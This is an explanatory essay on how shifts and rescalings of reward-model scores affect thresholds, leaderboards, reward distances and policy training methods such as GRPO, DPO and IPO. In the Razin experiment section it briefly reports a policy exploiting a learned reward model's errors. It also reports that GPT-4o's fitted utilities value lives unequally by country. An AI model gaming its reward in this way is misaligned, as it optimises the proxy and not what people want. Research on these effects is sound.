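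Meta's researchers used a threshold for the models in *Llama 2*. They apply the logistic function to each model's score, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and choose between the two numbers as follows:

- If the prompt has a tag marking it as potentially unsafe, or the safety number is below 0.15, use the safety number.
- Otherwise, use the helpfulness number.

They then reverse the logistic function and standardise the result. On their safety test set, 89% of the responses flagged by the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), and the threshold caught 55% of the unsafe responses (recall).

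The 0.15 threshold corresponds to a raw score of -1.73, so the rule depends on the safety model's zero point. A response with a raw safety score of -2.5 falls below the threshold, but it would pass if the constant for its prompt were 2 points higher. The tag also prevents this problem, because the safety model scores every response to a tagged prompt and the constant cancels when those responses are compared.

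On untagged prompts, the rule can also result in one model's score being ranked against the other's. Suppose one response has a safety score of 0.14, which is low enough to be flagged, so its combined score is also 0.14. A second response is safe but unhelpful, with a safety score of 0.90 and a helpfulness score of 0.10, so its combined score is 0.10. The flagged response ranks higher. Standardising afterwards can't correct this, because it preserves the order of the combined scores. How often this happens depends on how far the two models' ranges overlap.

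### Ratings on leaderboards

A leaderboard avoids the problem of prompt constants by giving each chatbot one score for all its answers. Leaderboards often express these scores on the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. On this scale, a lead of D points gives a win probability of

P = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400)).

The Elo model is the Bradley-Terry model in a different unit. If D is a gap in Elo points and d is the same gap in logits, setting 10^(-D/400) equal to exp(-d) gives D = 400d/ln(10), so one logit is about 174 Elo points.

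| Lead in Elo points | Lead in logits | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64.0% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 73.1% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 90.9% |

The zero point of the rating scale is a convention, so a chatbot rated 1,400 isn't "40% better" than one rated 1,000. Adding 1,000 to both ratings would turn the 40% into 20%, but the 400-point lead and the predicted 91% win rate would stay the same.

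The choice of convention affects how ratings change over time. Suppose a leaderboard fixes the average at 1,000 and lists three chatbots at 1,100, 1,000 and 900. Then a new chatbot joins that is 200 points better than the leader. To keep the average at 1,000, every rating has to drop by 75 points, so the old leader falls to 1,025 although it answers as well as before. If the leaderboard had fixed one chatbot's rating instead, the old ratings would not have changed.

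Ratings from two leaderboards are comparable only if something links them, such as a chatbot rated on both. If that chatbot has 1,200 points on the first and 1,050 on the second, adding 150 to every rating on the second aligns the zeros. This assumes that both leaderboards use the same unit, which can be checked with a second shared chatbot. If the two chatbots are 100 points apart on one leaderboard and 60 on the other, no single shift can align the ratings. The voters may differ in how consistently they choose, or the prompts may suit the chatbots differently.

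### How the zero affects the error bars

The convention for fixing the zero also changes how uncertain each rating looks. In *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) compare setting one item's score to zero with making all scores sum to zero. They prove that the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance among linear constraints.

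The reason is simple. Let β_i be item i's estimated score when the scores add up to zero. If we make one item the reference, the others' scores become β_i - β_ref, so the error in β_ref enters all of them. Across n items, the total variance rises by n times the variance of β_ref. (The covariances add up to zero because the scores do.)

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of favourite online activities at Carnegie Mellon University's statistics department during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Fifty-two people made 750 comparisons among 21 activities. The statistical package used "Virtual Meeting" as the reference because it came first in the data, but it appeared in only 8 comparisons. As a result, all the other activities' scores had very wide confidence intervals. When the scores were instead made to sum to zero, the interval for "Virtual Meeting" was wide and most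 of the others were fairly narrow.

If votes are close to even, a score based on k comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√k. This is 0.71 for an activity with 8 comparisons and 0.23 for one with 75, which is about the average number for the other activities. Using the activity with 8 comparisons as the reference raises the other's standard error from 0.23 to about 0.74, or from 40 to 129 Elo points.

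The gap between any two activities, and the standard error of that gap, are the same under both conventions. With "Virtual Meeting" as the reference, the scores of two other activities contain the same error, which widens both intervals but cancels in the difference, so the intervals may overlap widely even when the data clearly favour one activity. A leaderboard therefore needs to report the uncertainty of the difference between two chatbots' scores to show whether one is ahead.

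### Distances between reward functions

Developers sometimes want to know how similar two whole reward functions are, such as a learned reward and the true one in a benchmark. Training a policy on the learned reward and watching it act can mislead them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A above C and C above B. An agent trained on either reward goes to A. The error shows only when A becomes unreachable and the agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

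The size of the difference between two reward functions doesn't show whether they rank policies alike. Multiplying a reward by ten can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward is close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite order.

Gleave and colleagues therefore remove the harmless differences first. Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), replaces each reward R(s, a, s') for moving from state s to state s' by action a with

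R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') - R(s, A, S') - γR(S, A, S')].

E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S' and actions A, and γ is the discount factor. This step removes potential shaping, which doesn't change which policies are best. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1 - ρ)/2). Shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

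For a chatbot, we can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, and set γ to 0. EPIC then subtracts each prompt's average reward from R, which removes b(x). In the example with the tax rule and the limerick, the raw scores of Models A and B have a correlation of -0.6 and a distance of 0.89, although the models predict the same votes. After the subtraction, both models' scores are 0.5, -0.5, 0.5 and -0.5, and the distance is 0. If Model B's gap on the limericks were ten times as large, the two models would still rank every pair the same way, but the distance would be 0.34, because EPIC allows one multiplier for the whole reward function, not one per prompt.

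Gleave and colleagues prove that when a policy is optimised for the wrong reward, the return it loses is at most a constant times the EPIC distance between that reward and the true one. The constant depends on the size of the true reward, the discount factor, and how well the sampled transitions cover those the policies encounter.

EPIC's random draws are a weakness because they can combine states and actions that cannot occur together. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. Applied literally to a chatbot, EPIC would compare reward models on mismatched prompts and responses, such as a tax question paired with a limerick. Averaging only over responses to the same prompt, as in the example, avoids this. The 2022 paper proposes another distance, DARD, which uses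 the environment's actual transitions, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where data cover few of them.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, which is that EPIC's bound grows with the size of the rewards. Rewards can be large even if all policies earn nearly the same return, and the bound may then allow even the worst policy. STARC distances also treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only in how they spread an action's expected reward over its possible outcomes. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 1. The method removes these differences and potential shaping, divides what remains of each reward function by its size, and measures the distance between the results.

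A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, relative to the range of achievable returns. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some choice of policies leads to a large loss.

"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measured size in the same way. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, the distance had to be estimated from samples. A reward that differed from the original only by shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90, probably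 because sampling errors add up instead of cancelling. The estimate for the negative of the original reward was 1.71, and two other rewards fell in between, so the estimates were useful for ranking rewards but not as absolute distances.

### Comparing the utilities of language models

Researchers also fit preference models to choices that language models make. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a Thurstone model to each language model's answers:

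P = Φ((μ1 - μ2)/√(σ1² + σ2²)).

Φ is the normal distribution function, μ is an outcome's average utility, and σ is the spread of its noise, which can differ between outcomes. Each language model's utilities have their own arbitrary zero, because only differences in μ matter, and their own arbitrary unit, because the fit estimates σ along with μ.

Mazeika and colleagues compare language models by computing the cosine similarity between their lists of utilities. The similarity is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and -1 if it is a negative multiple. It therefore doesn't depend on the unit of each list, but it does depend on where zero is. For example, the utilities 1, 0 and -1 and their opposites, -1, 0 and 1, have a similarity of -1, but adding 10 to every number raises it to 0.99. When every list has an average of zero, cosine similarity equals the correlation that EPIC uses.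 Mazeika and colleagues also compute how much each outcome's utility varies between models of similar capability, which requires a common unit as well as a common zero. Giving every list an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would provide both.

On both measures, more capable models had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues attribute this to overlapping training data. Noise may instead explain part of the pattern, since they also found that less capable models chose less consistently. Random errors in two lists of utilities lower the correlation between them, even if the underlying preferences are the same.

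Standardised utilities also depend on the list of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the method to 144 scenarios about education, with ten queries for each of the 10,296 possible pairs. A scenario one standard deviation above the average of that list could be below the average of the original 500 outcomes. Researchers would need outcomes that appear in both lists to connect the two scales, just as they would need shared chatbots to connect two leaderboards.

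Exchange rates avoid the need for a common scale. For a good X, such as lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fit the curve

U_X(N) = a_X log(N) + b_X,

where N is the quantity. They then ask how many units of one good have the same utility as a given quantity of another. Shifts and rescalings don't change the quantities at which the two utilities are equal. The answer is a ratio of lives to lives, which researchers can compare between language models or average over them. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about 10 lives in the United States had the same utility as one life in Japan.

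Such an exchange rate depends on the slope a as well as on the difference between the two goods' constants. If both curves have a slope of 1 and their constants differ by 1.15, one unit of the preferred good is worth 3.2 units of the other. With a slope of 0.5, the same difference gives a rate of 10. An extreme exchange rate can therefore mean that a language model's choices strongly favour one country, or that they hardly respond to the number of lives.

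## Reward scale in policy training

When a developer trains a policy, the reward model's scores determine which responses become more likely. The usual goal is a high average reward without moving too far from the starting model. The formula for the best policy under this goal shows that adding an arbitrary constant to the scores doesn't change how the chatbot behaves, but multiplying them by an arbitrary factor can.

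### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, and π_ref(y) for the starting model's probability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

KL(π, π_ref) = sum over all y of π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

It is zero if the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

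(average reward under π) - β KL(π, π_ref).

The solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point for DPO, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. To check it, solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and put this into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

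β log Z - β KL(π, π*).

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is largest when π = π*.

Adding b(x) to all the rewards for prompt x multiplies both exp(r/β) and the normalizer Z by exp(b(x)/β), so the factor cancels and the best policy stays the same. Multiplying the rewards by a constant does not cancel in this way. Doubling them has the same effect as halving β, since 2r/β = r/(β/2).

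Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often. The best policy then gives the better one with probability σ((r1 - r2)/β).

| Reward gap | β | Probability of the better response | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.693 |

The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with β in place of the noise scale s, but the developer chooses β, whereas s describes the annotators. With β = 1, the policy gives the better response as often as annotators with s = 1 would pick it. With β = 0.1, the policy almost never gives a response that 27% of those annotators prefer.

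The effect of a reward gap also depends on the starting model. If that model gives the better response 1% of the time, a gap of 1 raises this to 2.7% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1.

β is therefore hard to carry over from one reward model to another. In the earlier example of a single vote, the fitted gap grew from about 2.2 after 100 training steps to 6.9 after 10,000. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would give the winner 90% of the time with the first gap and 99.9% with the second, depending only on when the developer stopped training the reward model. Temperature scaling helps by putting reward models for the same annotators into the same unit. The developer still has to choose β, because dividing the scores by T is the same as multiplying β by T.

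### A KL budget, or the best of n samples

A developer can also fix the KL divergence and let β adjust. The multiplier then no longer affects the policy, as Kallus pointed out. With a KL divergence of 0.111 and a reward gap of 1, β must be 1. If all rewards grow tenfold, β must also grow tenfold to keep the KL divergence at 0.111, and the policy still gives the better response 73% of the time.

The budget is an average over prompts, so rescaling rewards leaves the policy unchanged only if every prompt's rewards are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose there are two prompts like the one above and the rewards for one of them grow tenfold. With the same total budget, the policy now gives the better response with probability 82% for that prompt and 54% for the other. Always giving the better response requires a budget of 0.693 in this example, so a policy with a larger budget does so regardless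 of the size of the reward gap. Kallus rules this case out by assumption.

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n responses without training the policy, so only the order of the scores matters. With two equally likely responses and n = 4, it returns the higher-scoring one 94% of the time, whether their scores differ by 1 or by 0.001. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for this method.

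### Why developers subtract an average

Reinforcement learning searches for the best policy by sampling responses and taking many small steps. Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best, but it can make those steps erratic.

The policy again chooses between two equally likely responses, and its one adjustable number is the log odds of the better response. After each sample, the algorithm changes this number in proportion to the reward times the slope of the sampled response's log probability. The slope is 0.5 for the better response and -0.5 for the worse one.

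| Rewards | Step after sampling the better response | Step after sampling the worse response | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 101 and 100 | 50.5 | -50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 and -0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average step is the same in all three cases because the slopes, weighted by the responses' probabilities, add up to zero. But with rewards of 101 and 100, each step moves the policy sharply towards whichever response was sampled, and it takes many samples for these moves to average out. Subtracting the average reward reduces this noise, and in this example removes it completely. The reward minus a baseline such as this average is called the advantage.

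Rafailov and colleagues describe the RLHF pipeline that Ziegler and co-authors set out in 2019, and report that earlier developers normalised rewards to an average of zero to lower their variance.

Dividing rewards by a standard deviation is a separate step that sets their scale. Without a KL penalty, scaling rewards up mostly acts like increasing the step size. With a penalty, it changes the balance between reward and penalty. Dividing all rewards by their standard deviation over the whole dataset removes the reward model's multiplier, but may let the per-prompt constant b(x) affect training again. If two prompts each have responses scored 1 and 0, the overall standard deviation is 0.5 and the gap within each prompt becomes 2. Adding 20 to both scores for one prompt raises the standard deviation to about 10 and shrinks the gaps to about 0.1. At a fixed β, this makes the reward about twenty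 times weaker relative to the penalty. Subtracting each prompt's average before computing the standard deviation prevents this.

### GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) normalises within each prompt. Shao and co-authors introduced it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, and it became popular after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The algorithm samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage as

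(reward - group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Some policy training methods standardize rewards within each prompt by subtracting the mean reward of the sampled responses and dividing by the standard deviation. This cancels any added constant or positive multiplier, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. If the KL penalty is applied separately from the standardized reward, doubling the rewards at a fixed β has no effect, whereas without standardization it would be equivalent to halving β.

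Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to dividing by the standard deviation of each problem's rewards. They consider problems where a response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 - p)), so the division multiplies that problem's weight in training by 1/√(p(1 - p)). This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. The division therefore gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. They note that dividing by a standard deviation is common in reinforcement learning, but that developers typically compute it over a whole batch, which gives every problem the same weight.

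With eight responses per problem, the advantages are as follows.

| Group | Correct, undivided | Wrong, undivided | Correct, divided | Wrong, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct, 4 wrong | 0.50 | -0.50 | 1.00 | -1.00 |
| 7 correct, 1 wrong | 0.125 | -0.875 | 0.38 | -2.65 |

Dividing by the standard deviation narrows the lead that evenly split groups have over lopsided ones, but the even groups still have more influence on training. In a group with seven correct answers and one wrong one, the average size of the advantages is 0.66, against 1 in an even group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that lopsided groups get larger advantages, but that is true only of the single wrong answer, and the seven correct ones get small advantages.

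For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation is exactly equivalent to maximising 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), which builds on earlier work. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 - p)), the weight derived above. Raising a success rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to the new objective, while raising one from 89% to 99% adds 0.48. A developer may want this emphasis on problems the model almost always solves, or the matching emphasis on those it almost never solves, but dividing by the standard deviation is a choice about the training goal that is easy to mistake for routine normalisation.

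Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by response length, which penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with both methods and tested it on five benchmarks. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses much shorter, with similar reasoning performance. The methods differ in both divisions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either. Since removing the division by length would be expected to shorten responses, the results are weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

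Dr. GRPO is almost identical to an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each reward with the average reward of the other responses in the group. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for a group of J responses, the RLOO advantage is J/(J - 1) times the Dr. GRPO advantage. In the group with one wrong answer, that answer's RLOO advantage is 0 - 1 = -1, which is 8/7 of its Dr. GRPO advantage of -0.875. Adjusting the step size can offset a constant factor like this.

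*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses a different error, which neither method corrects. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no differences to learn from, so it drops out. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, the remaining groups of eight average 18% correct answers, so their mean makes the problem look easier than it is. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias but does not remove it.

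The division causes another problem when the reward model is learned. Like any standardising within a prompt, it removes the size of the gaps between rewards, so a tiny gap can change the policy as much as a wide one, even though the tiny gap is much more likely to be an error.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

Enlarging small reward gaps can also help, because a policy learns slowly from them. In the example with one adjustable number, the average step is p(1 - p)(r1 - r2), where p is the probability of the better response. With p = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives an average step of 0.25 and a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025, even though the rewards rank the two responses correctly in both cases.

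Razin and colleagues generalise this using reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy gives to a prompt. In the example it is p(1 - p)(r1 - r2)². They prove that the time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(-1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The result covers the true reward as well as the learned one, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

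Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so part of the effect of variance comes only from the choice of unit. Razin and colleagues remove that part by putting all reward models on the same overall scale. The remaining differences in variance reflect how well each reward model separates the responses that the policy tends to write. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still give nearly equal scores to all the likely ones, with large gaps only for responses that the policy almost never produces.

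To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five new reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share that used the policy's own responses, and made a sixth by compressing the true reward without changing its ranking. The table shows some of these six.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
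|---|---|---|
| Learned, all comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. This advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the learned model's errors.

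After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, -0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation may not hold generally. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise as much. Which reward model worked best also depended on the policy.

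When reward variance is low because the likely responses have small but correct reward gaps, GRPO can help by dividing by the standard deviation, which brings policy updates back to normal size. The division can't help if the policy hardly ever writes the good response. A response with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight, and the other groups contain no reward gap between it and the other responses to enlarge.

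### DPO and near-unanimous votes

DPO has no separate reward model whose scores a developer could rescale. Its loss for each vote is

-log σ(βh),

where h is the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the starting model. The quantity βh takes the place of the reward gap. The logistic link and the KL coefficient are both part of the loss.

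The unit of the reward still matters, however. If 73% of annotators prefer a response, DPO trains the policy toward βh = 0.99, so h = 0.99/β. If noisier annotators with the same preferences split 62 to 38, the target for h is about half as large. The policy moves about half as far because the annotators are less consistent, just as if the developer had doubled β.

Unanimous votes can cancel the effect of the KL penalty, which should hold the policy near its starting point. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a response that always beats another. The logistic link requires an infinite reward gap between the two, so the best policy never gives the losing response, whatever the value of β. This can happen even when the true preference isn't unanimous. If 80% of people prefer the first response,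 three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with one vote is always unanimous.

Ordinary RLHF has the same infinite reward gap in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model and it ends up underfitted, so its reward gaps stay finite and β still limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although a developer can still stop training early.

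Their remedy starts from a more general objective. Let y be a response from the policy and y' one from the model that produced the training data. The goal is to maximise

(average of Ψ(P(y beats y'))) - β KL(π, π_ref),

where Ψ is any increasing function. If Ψ takes the log odds, the Bradley-Terry model turns Ψ(P) into r(y) - r(y'). Averaging over y' subtracts a constant, and the result is ordinary RLHF. If Ψ leaves the probability as it is, the reward for a response is its average win rate, which lies between 0 and 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call this identity preference optimisation (IPO).

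Like DPO, IPO can train directly on votes. The loss for each vote, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also gives it, is

(h - 1/(2β))².

If a share p of annotators prefers one response to another, the IPO loss for that pair is lowest at h = (2p - 1)/(2β), or equivalently p = 1/2 + βh. So on a single pair, IPO behaves like a linear link. The table compares the values of βh at the minimum for each of the two methods.

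| Vote share | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no limit | 0.50 |

Under IPO, a unanimous vote moves the policy only slightly further than a 99% majority does. With equal starting probabilities, the policy produces the unanimously preferred response 62% of the time if β = 1 and 99.3% if β = 0.1, so the developer can again use β to control how far the policy moves. But the same β restrains the policy much more in IPO than in DPO. For a 73% majority, IPO moves the log odds less than a quarter as far as DPO does.

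*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for choosing IPO, that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can overwhelm the KL term. IPO did better than DPO when Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared them on simple choice problems, but this is weak evidence of how they compare in chatbots.

The bound can also prevent the policy from changing as much as it needs to. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target is relative to the starting model. If that model is 1,000 times as likely to give the rejected response as the chosen one and β = 0.1, reaching the target of h = 5 still leaves the rejected response almost seven times as likely.

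### Bending the reward

A developer who keeps the reward model can limit the influence of large gaps by transforming the scores before training the policy. Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid, which appeared earlier as a way to combine helpfulness and safety, also does this for a single reward. They ask for a policy that writes as the starting model would if we kept only its "good" responses, where good means preferred to a reference response. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives response y with probability proportional to

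π_ref(y) P(y is good).

When the KL penalty has weight β = 1, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(u(y)), where π_ref is the reference policy and u is the transformed reward. This matches the reference policy conditioned on y being good if u(y) = log P(y is good). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that log-probability is log σ(r(y) - r_ref), where r is the original reward and r_ref is the reference reward it is compared with.

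Another option is the plain sigmoid, σ(r - r_ref), which is the win rate against the reference response. This makes it IPO's reward with a single fixed opponent. The table shows the ratio of the better response's probability to the other's after training, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities.

| Win rates against the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 11.0 | 10.0 | 1.09 |
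| 50% and 73% | 2.7 | 1.46 | 1.26 |
| 99% and 99.9% | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Wang and colleagues use the last pair to argue against raw scores. Once a response already beats a good reference 99% of the time, people would hardly notice a further improvement, and the reward model probably can't detect one reliably. The raw score still makes the slightly better response ten times as likely. Both the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid remove this incentive. Among poor responses, the log-sigmoid still strongly favours a poor one over a terrible one, which pushes the policy to fix its worst answers. The sigmoid treats them almost alike, so a policy that starts with only terrible answers would get little signal from it.

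In experiments with one reward at a time, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness or harmlessness data and varied the strength of the KL penalty. At the same distance from the starting model, training with the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than training with the raw score. They measured win rates with two judges, a prompted PaLM 2 model and a larger reward model. Under the larger reward model, a response won if it beat 85% of the starting model's responses on helpfulness, or 95% on harmlessness. This judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward model used to train the policy, so errors in those data could affect both in the same way.

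When the scores are transformed before policy training, changing β can no longer undo a change in their scale, as it can with raw scores. The log-sigmoid turns leads of 1 and 2 over the reference into -0.313 and -0.127, a gap of 0.186. Doubling the leads to 2 and 4 shrinks the gap to 0.109, because both responses are now on a flatter part of the curve. Changing β afterwards rescales all the transformed gaps by the same factor, so it can't restore their ratios. An overconfident reward model, whose score differences are too large, would therefore make the policy stop improving its answers too early, so temperature scaling is worth doing before the transformation.

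### Which changes each use tolerates

The table lists the uses of reward scores discussed so far. "Yes" means that the change leaves the result the same when all other settings are fixed. The table assumes one multiplier for all prompts, but the results of GRPO and best-of-n sampling also stay the same if the multiplier differs between prompts. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, any increasing transformation is a shift and a rescaling, so it doesn't change GRPO's result either. The table omits DPO and IPO because they train on votes and have no scores to change.

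| Use of the scores | Same shift for all prompts | Prompt-dependent shift b(x) | Rescaling | Any increasing transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting votes between responses to one prompt | yes | yes | no | no |
| Best-of-n sampling | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One fixed threshold for all prompts | no | no | no | no |
| Ranking policies by average score, same prompts | yes | yes | yes | no |
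| Ranking policies by average score, different prompts | yes | no | yes | no |
| Optimum with a KL penalty and fixed β | yes | yes | no | no |
| The same, after dividing by the dataset's standard deviation | yes | no | yes | no |
| Optimum with a fixed KL budget | yes | yes | yes | no |
| GRPO advantages | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dr. GRPO and RLOO advantages | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sigmoid or log-sigmoid of the lead over a reference | yes | yes | no | no |
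| Sigmoid or log-sigmoid of the raw score | no | no | no | no |
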